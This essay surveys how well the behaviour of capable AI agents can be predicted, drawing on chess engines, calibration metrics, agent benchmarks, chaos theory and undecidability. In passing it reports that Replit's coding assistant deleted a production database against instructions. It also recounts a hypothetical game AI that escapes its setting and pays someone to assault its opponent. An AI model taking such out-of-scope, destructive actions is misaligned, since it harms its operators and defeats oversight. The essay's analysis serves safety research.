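# Predictability and Capability in AI Agents

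## What it means to predict an agent

An AI agent is a system that observes its situation, chooses an action, and then acts again based on the result. Examples include a chess program and a language model that reads a bug report, searches a company's code, edits a file and runs the tests. People who build, buy or regulate such a system want to know in advance what it will do. They can usually predict what ordinary software will do, but researchers disagree about whether they can also predict highly capable agents, or only agents with narrow tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building general-purpose AI at or above human level, argues that narrow AI is about as predictable as conventional software, while general-purpose AI can be unpredictable in the domains it covers, the sorts of things it does and its actual outputs.

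Much of the disagreement depends on what "predict" means. Stockfish, a strong open-source chess program, always plays the same move from the same position if it runs on one processor thread with fixed settings and a fixed search depth. A spectator of ordinary strength still cannot predict the move. Now consider an agent that flips a fair coin at every step to decide whether to go left or right. Nobody can predict its next turn with better than 50% accuracy, however much computing power they have. Yet over 10,000 steps, the share of left turns will fall between 49% and 51% about 95 times in 100. An agent can therefore be deterministic but hard for an observer to predict, or random at each step but predictable over many steps.

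An agent's policy is the rule, deterministic or random, by which it chooses its next action based on what it has observed. A run is one attempt at one task, and the trajectory is the full sequence of outputs, actions and observations in that run. Capability is how well the agent performs on a stated set of tasks. Task scope is the range of situations, actions and lengths of work a task allows. Sorting invoices into four folders has a small scope, while "fix whatever is wrong with our website" has a large one.

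The predictor is whoever or whatever makes the forecast: a person, a second model, a statistical procedure, or the agent itself when it states how confident it is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a formal framework for the subject, makes unpredictability relative to the predictor from the start:

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p, v)\big]$$

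Here $\mathcal{F}_b$ is a family of predictors that share a budget $b$ of resources such as computing power and data, $v$ is what actually happens, and $S$ is a penalty for a bad forecast. Unpredictability is the penalty that the best predictor in the family still incurs. Under this definition, Stockfish is hard for the spectator to predict but perfectly predictable for a second copy of Stockfish with the same settings. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an online encyclopedia entry on agents that outthink their designers, also qualifies its claim about chess by the predictor's resources, saying that the author of a superhuman program gives up foreseeing its exact moves "without machine aid".

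Prediction depends as much on what the predictor knows as on how fast it computes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who can watch an agent but cannot look inside it. Several internal models of the world may fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices in a new situation. The paper therefore distinguishes weak predictability, where the observer can rule out at least one action in the new situation, from strong predictability, where the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for a safety case if the action ruled out is the dangerous one.

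### How a language model acts

Most of the agents in the recent evidence have a language model at their centre. The model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The computer then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so in theory it writes the same text every time.

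In practice it does not, mostly because of small numerical differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for newer Claude models says that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on older ones. From Claude Opus 4.7 onward, a request with any non-default temperature returns an error. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page says that the parameters a developer can set differ by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, so developers who want repeatable behaviour often have no setting to adjust.

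A language model only produces text. The scaffold, a program around the model, turns some of that text into actions. It gives the model a context (instructions, the task, a list of tools), and the model writes a response. The response may include a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a search command for the shell. The scaffold runs the command, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model stops or runs out of budget. Every token influences all the later ones, so a different word early on can lead to a different command, which changes what the agent sees next.

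### Three levels of prediction

An observer can try to predict an agent's exact next action or output (action-level prediction), the result of a run, such as who wins or whether the task gets solved (outcome-level prediction), or how often a behaviour occurs over many cases (rate-level prediction). A spectator is bad at predicting Stockfish's moves in a chess game but very good at predicting the result when its opponent is an amateur. The coin agent is predictable only at the rate level.

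A real agent can show all three at once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three openly available language models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a real reported problem in open-source code and automated tests judge the fix. One task was to add a method to the part of Django, a web framework, that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of the same agent (Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, in a minimal scaffold) began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

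So a predictor that got the first 93 tokens right would have gone wrong at the next one, and the same forecast of the outcome would have been right for one run and wrong for the other. The agent's success rate over the whole benchmark is easier to predict. It averaged 16.4%, and its ten passes ranged from 14.4% to 18.0%. Across all twelve combinations, the best and worst of ten passes were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. That is close enough for a manager planning staff time, but not for a researcher who wants to know whether a two-point improvement is real. The rate stays this predictable only while the mix of tasks stays the same.

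Action-level scores depend on how finely one describes an action. Both Django runs opened with a call to the same shell tool and the same search program, so a predictor that only had to name the tool would have been right both times. Outcome-level scores can be high even when the predictor knows nothing about which tasks the agent can do. Someone who answered "it will fail" to every task would have been right about 84% of the time with this agent.

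The useful thing to predict about an agent is which tasks it will succeed at. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving cars that are equally capable on average, each with a performance of 62.5%. One car's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and a simple curve fitted to that one variable predicts it well, so a passenger could look at the route and decide whether to take that car. For two others, simple curves can't capture any pattern in the successes and failures, even with both bends and fog as inputs.

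*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* goes further and argues that success and safety are better targets for prediction than full behaviour. Foreseeing every step is impractical, and people often use AI for outputs they could not have produced themselves. This seems right, but it depends heavily on choosing the right outcome to predict. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe how Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A forecast of whether the assistant would finish its programming task would not have covered the deletion.

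All three levels concern an agent that already exists; forecasting what abilities a future model will have is a different question.

### Determinism, consistency and predictability

Determinism means that the same complete starting conditions always give the same behaviour. In *Stockfish randomicity*, a discussion among chess programmers, syzygy (2023) calls the determinism of a single-threaded search fake, because the program plays different moves if you change the size of its hash table, where it stores positions it has already examined. The table size is therefore one of the starting conditions a spectator would need to know.

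Consistency is how similar an agent's behaviour or results are when it repeats the same task. Measuring it requires only reruns. Rabanser and colleagues measure it separately for outcomes, for trajectories (whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order) and for resources such as time and money. Their score for outcomes is the average over tasks of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that solved the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

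Predictability also involves a predictor. An agent that gives the same answer in every rerun may still surprise everyone on a new task. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success. This is outcome-level prediction with the agent as its own predictor. It helps a person decide whether to check the work, but it leaves out what other predictors could do.

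They also describe consistency and predictability as independent of capability, so a strong agent can be erratic and a weak one dependable. This is true at middling success rates but can't be true near 0% or 100%. An agent that solves 95% of runs must score at least 0.81 on their outcome measure, because there is little room left for mixed results. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about forecasts, which become trivial when an agent always succeeds or always fails. A rise in outcome-level predictability may therefore mean only that the tasks have become easy for the agent, and it doesn't show whether anyone could foresee the agent's actions.

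### The measures

Match accuracy, the simplest score for action-level prediction, is the share of cases in which the predictor's first guess is the action the agent took. High match accuracy can be misleading when trajectories are long. If a predictor gets 99% of single actions right and its errors are independent, it will get every action in a 100-action trajectory right only about 37% of the time.

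Entropy measures how spread out a choice is. For options with probabilities $p_i$ it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits (with natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits). A fair coin has 1 bit, twenty equally likely chess moves have 4.3, and the 60/30/10 token choice above has 1.3, which falls to about 0.86 at temperature 0.5. The entropy of an agent's own choice of action is called policy entropy. It limits how well anyone can predict the action without seeing the random draw. Low policy entropy does not guarantee that an agent is easy to predict. Stockfish on a single thread has a policy entropy of zero, but this does not help the spectator predict its moves.

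The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average of $(c - y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1, so that higher is better. The expected score is best when the forecaster states their true belief. Some of the penalty may be unavoidable. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecaster still averages 0.21.

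Calibration is a weaker requirement. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. The usual check is to group forecasts by stated probability, then average the gaps between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. A calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. Arbital's companion entry, *Vingean uncertainty*, gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a 5% chance to each of a chess program's 20 legal moves. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated because exactly one of the 20 moves is played each time, but the forecast doesn't help identify which one.

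The last two measures concern repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and it suits work where a test can pick out the good attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark with tasks such as customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, for settings where every customer needs the right answer. With k = 1 the two coincide in the ordinary success rate. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats that rate as the agent's capability and success on every repeated run as its reliability. To estimate either measure for one task, run it n times, count the c successes, and compute

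$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and then average over tasks.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success in each run, independent of the other runs, its chance of succeeding in all five of five runs (pass^5) is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Its chance of succeeding in at least one of the five (pass@5) is $1 - 0.2^5$, or about 99.97%.

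The calculation depends on the runs being independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that if the runs share a hidden condition that shifts their chances of success together, pass^k is equal to or higher than the simple power. Task difficulty is such a condition when results are averaged over a benchmark. An agent that always solves the same four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 80%, but its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 80%. Someone who predicts an 80% chance of success on every task is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16, while someone who knows which tasks the agent solves scores 0.

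Real agents lie in between. In the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt in the scaffold it was trained with. If every task had offered the same independent 34.4% chance, the agent would have solved about 0.5% of tasks in all five attempts (pass^5) and about 88% in at least one (pass@5). The measured figures were 15.5% and 52.9%. The agent therefore failed all five attempts on about 47% of tasks and had mixed results on about 37%. For the tasks it always or never solved, earlier runs are a good guide to the next one.

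## Arguments about predicting an agent more capable than the predictor

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. None of its programmers could play that well, so none of them could have predicted its move in every position within the time limits of a game. A programmer who could do that would have been able to play exactly as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted.

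Arbital generalizes this as Vinge's Principle, which holds that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one when the task is too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than a human's. In a rejection letter that Arbital quotes, the editor John Campbell told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story.

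The argument is sound, but its conclusion is narrow. A weaker player who cannot predict every move of a stronger one may still predict most of them. A programmer who could predict 95% of Deep Blue's moves would miss about two in a 40-move game, and those two might be the ones that beat Kasparov. The argument also covers only agents that are better at choosing actions, not those that are better at carrying them out. Someone who knows the right chess move can play it, but someone who foresees every shot of a tennis champion still can't hit those shots. Failing to predict a player also does not show that the player is stronger, because two grandmasters of equal strength often prefer different moves in the same position.

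Vinge's Principle matters most to people who build agents or let agents build other agents. Whoever approves a more capable successor has to do so without knowing its exact inputs, internal states or outputs. Deep Blue's programmers lacked this knowledge too, but they knew how the program searched through possible continuations and compared them, so they had good reason to believe that it would try to win.

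### Uncertain moves and a predictable result

As a chess program gets stronger, a spectator becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what it can mean for a weak player to believe that Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". To guess either player's next move, Yudkowsky would pick the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His beliefs about the two players differ only in that he expects Kasparov to win. In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he expects to arrive because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the streets.

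Someone can be unsure of every step and still be sure of the result, even though the steps produce the result. Arbital explains this with an imaginary second player called RandomBlue. In each position, the spectator writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but the spectator expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

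Suppose that 30 times in a game the spectator sees two moves that look equally good, but one of them loses. The spectator gives each a 50% chance. RandomBlue has a $0.5^{30}$ chance, about one in a billion, of avoiding the losing move all 30 times. Deep Blue searches far enough ahead to find the loss, so it avoids the losing move every time. The 50% is RandomBlue's chance of blundering, but for Deep Blue it reflects the spectator's ignorance about which move is the blunder, which doesn't affect how well Deep Blue plays.

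A better forecaster would therefore produce a better RandomBlue. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, another 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, imagines a version that uses Kasparov's own probabilities for his moves, and expects it to easily beat ordinary players. If the forecaster had completely solved chess, it would assign probability only to correct moves, and RandomBlue would play perfectly.

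The spectator should also react differently to surprising moves from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move the spectator thought unlikely, it has probably found something the spectator missed, so the spectator's prospects are worse than they seemed. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a bad move picked at random, so the spectator's prospects have improved.

Systems that aren't intelligent agents can also reach a predictable result through unpredictable steps. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Anyone can predict the temperature of the room, but nobody can predict when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and how many people will be there. A chess player who picks legal moves at random is also hard to predict move by move, and reliably loses. Kasparov and Deep Blue are distinctive because a spectator can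 predict the result from the player's goal and skill, without having to work through the moves.

The forecast then depends on how well the observer knows the agent's goal. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, extends the chess example to AI in the real world. It argues that the smarter an AI is, the harder its exact actions are to predict, and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve whatever goal it pursues. The rules of chess specify the goal, but an observer may not know what goal an agent has learned in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on what they call the prediction problem, imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth. Outside the labyrinth, with access to red paint, it starts painting the ground red because it had learned to prefer red ground.

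They conclude that nobody can use an agent's goal as a shortcut to predicting its behaviour, because finding out the goal already requires such predictions. This seems too strong. Yudkowsky knows what his friend wants from the friend's past behaviour, well enough to get into the car. But finding out the goal is a real problem when an agent was trained in conditions very different from those it now works in, and in that case greater capability does not make the outcome easier to foresee.

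### Yampolskiy's proof and its successor

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the Deep Blue argument into a general impossibility proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

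Yampolskiy concedes that forecasts can still do better than chance, and the subtitle of the journal version limits the claim to predicting "all actions" of a smarter agent. He also reviews what other writers think people could foresee about a superintelligence. For example, it presumably could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemists know the rules of that domain very well. A predictor who knows what is physically possible can rule out some actions without knowing which of the remaining ones the agent will choose.

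Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. That does not follow from the proof. Spectators can't foresee Stockfish's moves, but a few lines of code that check each move against the rules can guarantee that it never plays an illegal one. Yampolskiy's better point is that there are infinitely many paths to any goal and most of them have bad side effects. It is much harder to check for harmful side effects in the open world than for illegal chess moves. But that is because harm is hard to specify, which would be true even if the agent were no smarter than its designers.

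A later version of the argument, by Max_He-Ho, a doctoral student in the philosophy of AI, uses the terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Such an agent tries to choose the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. For an agent that does this perfectly, the value of being in state $s$ is

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_*(S_{t+1}) \;\big|\; S_t = s,\, A_t = a\big]$$

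where $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward, $S_{t+1}$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To work out the expectation, the agent needs a world model, meaning some representation of how its surroundings respond to what it does. An observer who wants to predict the agent's choice has to reproduce those values, and therefore the world model behind them. If being more intelligent means having a better world model, a less intelligent observer has a worse one and can't reproduce the agent's.

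Yampolskiy's proof concerns only a system smarter than any person. In the later version, prediction gets harder with every improvement in the agent's model, so the argument would already apply to agents well short of superintelligence. The later version also addresses the objection that a weaker predictor might make up for a worse model by being faster. It replies that training pushes capable agents towards speed and compactness too, and that artificial neural networks are already much faster than people. This is a fair reply if the predictor is a person working without computers, but it is weak if that person has a lot of computing power.

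### What the two arguments leave out

Both arguments assume that the predictor is an unaided mind. With a second copy of Stockfish, however, a spectator could predict the program's moves. One reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's Principle points out that a person could even work through Deep Blue's computations on paper, although this would take an infeasible amount of time. Yampolskiy infers that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions is as smart as the agent, but this holds only if the predictor is taken to include the second copy, or the paper and the time the calculation takes.

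To get answers as good as the agent's, a predictor generally has to run a similar program with similar resources, run a cruder program for longer, or find a better program. A copy of the agent also needs the same inputs as the original, and if the agent's runs differ from one another, the copy gives only a probability for each action.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to rule out methods that require less computation. Their premise is that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates. If there were a simple procedure for telling whether a highly intelligent agent would do harm, the agent could run it on itself and skip the deliberation. This would contradict the premise, so they conclude that no such procedure exists. They grant that an outsider with detailed knowledge of the agent's mechanism could predict it in principle, but only with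 much more computation than the deliberation itself requires. They also say they have no argument from first principles for the premise.

The argument also conflates predicting the result of a deliberation with predicting a property of that result. A person may not know whether they will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but they know they won't choose to eat the plate. Most safety forecasts resemble the prediction about the plate. Yampolskiy also cites undecidability theorems, but CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) explains that these rule out a procedure that works for every possible program, while still allowing predictions about a particular one.

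An agent can also be more capable than an observer overall but worse at some tasks. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but can't do anything with them. A human who would lose almost every game to Stockfish can predict that this one will be a draw. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search gets close enough to the 50-move rule, which makes a game a draw if it goes on too long without a capture or a pawn move.

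Some tasks are so easy that superior intelligence makes no difference. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategy can always draw, even against a perfect program. The person may not be able to predict the program's exact moves, because all nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides play well afterwards. But they can list the moves that don't lose and predict a draw.

On harder tasks, the claim about world models is true of the agent's behaviour as a whole but often false of a single decision. Suppose an agent rates two actions at 0.70 and 0.40, and a predictor with a cruder model rates them at 0.60 and 0.50. Both of the predictor's estimates are wrong, but it still correctly predicts that the agent will choose the first action. The prediction will be correct whenever each estimate is off by less than half the gap between the agent's ratings of its best and second-best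 options. A worse model is therefore good enough when one option is clearly better and the predictor knows about all the options. It can fail when the options are close, or when the agent has noticed something important that the predictor has missed. Experiments on predicting moves give some idea of how often each case comes up.

### Cognitive uncontainability

In chess, an observer can at least list the legal moves. Outside chess, an agent may do something the observer never thought of. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* is about such agents, whose possible strategies a human mind can't fully survey.

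Superior intelligence is the classic cause of uncontainability, but an agent less competent than its observer can be uncontainable too. It may search among options that people find hard to handle and come up with strategies nobody expected, even though a person would have done the job better overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. An observer's surprise is therefore poor evidence that an agent is clever. Such cases also undermine Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the predictor. The coin-flipping agent is another counterexample, since it has practically no intelligence and surprises all observers equally often, however intelligent they are.

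Arbital calls the more extreme form strong cognitive uncontainability. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces. The same person could have studied a sketch of an air conditioner without recognising it as a solution, because the facts that make it work were still unknown. This difference matters if a human is supposed to approve an agent's plans before it carries them out. A reviewer may be able to judge a plan they could not have thought of, but seeing it in advance doesn't help much if it depends on facts they don't know.

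It is disputed how often a more capable agent will find strategies that its predictor could not anticipate. Arbital cites the complexity of human psychology, where people keep discovering new ways to manipulate one another, and the fact that nobody in the 10th century could have anticipated the methods of the 20th. The main counterargument is that some domains are well understood, as with lead and gold. Each side is probably right about different domains, in which case an agent's task scope matters at least as much as its intelligence.

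However, an agent with a narrow task can still have a wide scope if it can affect things outside that task. Arbital's perfect noughts-and-crosses player is easy to contain as long as it can only mark squares. In Arbital's hypothetical, it then learns to use its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. This is far-fetched, but coding agents with a shell and a network connection have plenty of ordinary ways to act outside their task.

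### What an observer can still rule out

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment if the observer has watched the agent in the old one and knows how the two environments differ.

The paper assumes that the agent is competent in two senses. The agent chooses whichever action has the highest expected payoff according to its world model, and that model is right about the effects of every action in the environment where the observer has watched the agent. The paper calls the second condition grounding. Competence helps the observer by limiting what the agent could believe. The agent's beliefs must fit the data, and the observer can use the same data to work out what those beliefs could be.

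The paper's running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original clinic, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. For these patients, B always works and A works half the time. The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the AI choose?

B looks better among the 40% of patients whose responses have been observed, where its advantage is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment once their blood pressure has changed. In the worst case for B, A would work for everyone in that 60% and B for no one, making B's overall advantage 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. In the best case, the reverse would happen, and B's advantage would be 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The AI could believe that B's advantage is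 anywhere between those limits, and since the range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The paper confirms this with two world models that match the original data exactly. In one, B would work for 80% of patients in the new clinic and A for 20%. In the other, B would work for 40% and A for 80%. An AI with either model would behave perfectly in the original clinic, but the two AIs would make opposite choices in the new one.

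Now suppose that 90% of the original patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates. B's advantage among them would be 0.45, and the unfamiliar 10% could reduce it by at most 0.1. B would come out at least 0.35 ahead in every model that fits the data, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. In this example, the observer can rule out A exactly when

$$P_B(z,\, Y=1) + P_A(z,\, Y=0) > 1$$

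The first term is the share of all patients who have blood pressure $z$ and recover when they get B, and the second is the share who have blood pressure $z$ and don't recover when they get A. The sum is 0.6 if 40% of patients have that blood pressure, and 1.35 if 90% do. At these success rates, the sum reaches 1 when two-thirds of the original patients have blood pressure $z$, the level everyone will have in the new clinic.

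The observer does not need to be as capable as the AI to do this calculation. Someone with no medical training could do it, given the data. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the new environment resembles the old one, and watching the agent perform competently in several environments narrows the range further.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the original clinic can be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, the worst case for B falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI is pursuing a substitute for recovery that is present in at least 90% of the patients who recover, the worst case is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to recovery, as in the example of the robot and the red paint, the worst case is −1, which gives the observer no information.

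The paper also proves that if the AI knows that something about patients' blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action, however much data there is from before the change. Some statistics about the new patients help a little. If the observer and the AI both know that 90% of them have the relevant blood pressure, the worst case for B among those patients rises from −1 to about −0.55, which is still too low to exclude either treatment.

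Even in the original clinic, some questions about the AI's beliefs can't be answered from its behaviour. Under one common definition, a decision is fair if it would have been worth just as much to the same person had they belonged to a different group. The paper shows that any observed behaviour is compatible both with an AI that believes its decisions are fair in this sense and with one that believes they are far from fair.

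The observer needs to know what happens after every action in every kind of situation, so the agent must sometimes try each action in each kind of situation. If an agent always gave B to patients with one level of blood pressure and A to everyone else, the observer could predict it very easily in the original clinic but would have no record of how the first group responds to A or the second to B. The observer would then have less evidence for predicting the agent when it moved somewhere new.

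## Why a deterministic agent can be unpredictable and an optimal one random

The Deep Blue argument applies only when an agent is better at its task than the person trying to predict it. Prediction can also fail for reasons unrelated to skill. A formula simple enough for a pocket calculator can produce numbers that nobody can predict without knowing the exact starting value, and in some games even the best possible player has to choose moves at random.

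### Small errors that grow

The logistic map turns a number between 0 and 1 into another number:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

Biologists have used the logistic map, $x_{n+1} = r x_n (1 - x_n)$, as a simple model of an animal population, where $x$ is the size of the population relative to its maximum and $r$ is a growth rate. With $r = 4$ and a starting value of 0.3, the next three values are 0.84, 0.5376 and about 0.994. Each value is completely determined by the one before it, but suppose an observer's measurement of the starting value is off by $10^{-10}$. The error doubles on average at each step, so after 33 steps it has grown to about $10^{-10} \times 2^{33} \approx 0.86$, which is most of the range, and the forecast is useless from then on.

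The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast such errors grow:

$$\lambda = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \ln |f'(x_i)|$$

In the logistic map, each step multiplies a small error by about $f'(x) = r(1 - 2x)$. At $r = 4$ the size of this factor ranges from 0 at $x = 0.5$ to 4 at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Its logarithm averages $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so small errors double per step on average. This average logarithm is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. At $r = 3.2$ the exponent is about −0.92, so small errors shrink by about 60% per step on average, and almost every starting value leads to the same alternation between 0.513 and 0.799.

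Measuring the starting value more precisely extends the forecast only slowly. An observer who measures it to 20 decimal places instead of 10 can forecast about 66 steps instead of 33. In the logistic map, some finite accuracy is enough to forecast any given number of steps. A commenter on the online essay *more on predicting agents* argues that for many nonlinear systems no model is accurate enough beyond a certain point, which is too strong for this map. But a forecast of 1,000 steps would take about 300 decimal places, and nobody can measure a population that well.

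Rates are much easier to predict than individual values. At $r = 4$, nearly every starting value produces a sequence with half its values above 0.5 and about 20% above 0.9. An observer who cannot predict the 40th value can still forecast these shares.

Chaos is less of an obstacle to predicting a software agent than it looks, because an observer can copy the agent's starting state exactly. The copy must also do its arithmetic in exactly the same way. Two computers that round differently in the sixteenth decimal place will disagree completely about the logistic map after some 53 steps, and rounding differences can also make two runs of a language model diverge. The physical world is harder to predict, since nobody can copy the weather or a crowd. But competent agents often cancel small errors. A self-driving car that has drifted a few centimetres steers back to the middle of its lane, so two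 trips that start slightly differently become more alike, as with the logistic map at $r = 3.2$. In such cases a more capable agent is less sensitive to its starting conditions.

### What no general procedure can decide

An observer who has an agent's complete code and exact starting state may still be unable to predict whether the agent will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question, known as the halting problem, for every program and every input.

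Suppose a program H could always tell correctly whether a piece of code stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes a piece of code and runs H to find out whether that code stops when given itself as input. If H's answer is "stops", D runs forever, and if H's answer is "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own code, H's answer about D is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

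In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, an agent might first run a harmless program M, then delete a customer database if M ever stops. A procedure that could determine, for every agent, whether it will ever delete the database could also determine whether M stops. The halting problem is undecidable, so no procedure can do this for every M, and therefore none can predict the deletion for every agent.

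As CSER noted, such theorems still allow answers about a particular agent. If an agent has no access to the database, its owner can be sure the agent won't delete it. A checker can also be allowed to answer "don't know", and a cautious company could refuse to deploy any agent the checker doesn't clear. This would block some harmless agents but let no harmful ones through.

The theorems also assume that programs can have unlimited time and memory. If an agent can take at most 1,000 actions, an observer with a copy of the agent and its surroundings can run the copy to the end and see what it does. Even without a time limit, a closed program with $m$ bits of memory has only $2^m$ possible states, so within $2^m$ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. The question is therefore decidable in principle for any real computer. But 300 bits already allow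 about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. The practical difficulty of predicting real agents therefore comes mainly from the amount of computation required rather than from undecidability.

Even for a particular program, a good description of what it does may not show whether it ever stops. Mathematicians study Turing machines, very simple abstract computers, to find out which machine of a given size runs longest before stopping. According to *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a Russian news report, a system that Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built on the Gemini model studied 11 six-state machines for which no documented analysis existed. It found rules that each cover many steps of a machine's computation and proved them in the proof checker Lean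 4. The rules let anyone skip ahead in these computations, but it is still unknown whether the machines ever stop.

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) tries to link undecidability to agents in particular. It proves that for any agent that meets the paper's definition of autonomy, there is at least one property for which no procedure can determine, for every starting state, whether the agent and its environment will ever have it. This is not much of an obstacle to someone overseeing an agent, because the undecidable property may be one that nobody cares about, and the overseer usually wants to know about the next week rather than all of time.

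### Computation without a shortcut

A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting it takes almost as many steps of computation as the system itself goes through. He thinks irreducibility is common, even among very simple systems.

Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30, which works on a row of black and white cells. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, then in the next row the cell takes its left-hand neighbour's current colour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern whose central column looks random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions: whether that column ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run,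 and whether finding the $n$th cell always takes at least about $n$ steps. Running the rule directly takes about $n^2$ cell updates.

Rule 30 is the reverse of the logistic map at $r = 4$, which has a shortcut but punishes any error in the starting value. If $x_0 = \sin^2\theta$, then

$$x_n = \sin^2(2^n\theta)$$

so an observer can go straight to the 1,000th value without working out the 999 before it, as long as they know $\theta$ precisely enough. With Rule 30 the observer knows the starting row perfectly, but nobody has published a shortcut to the central column.

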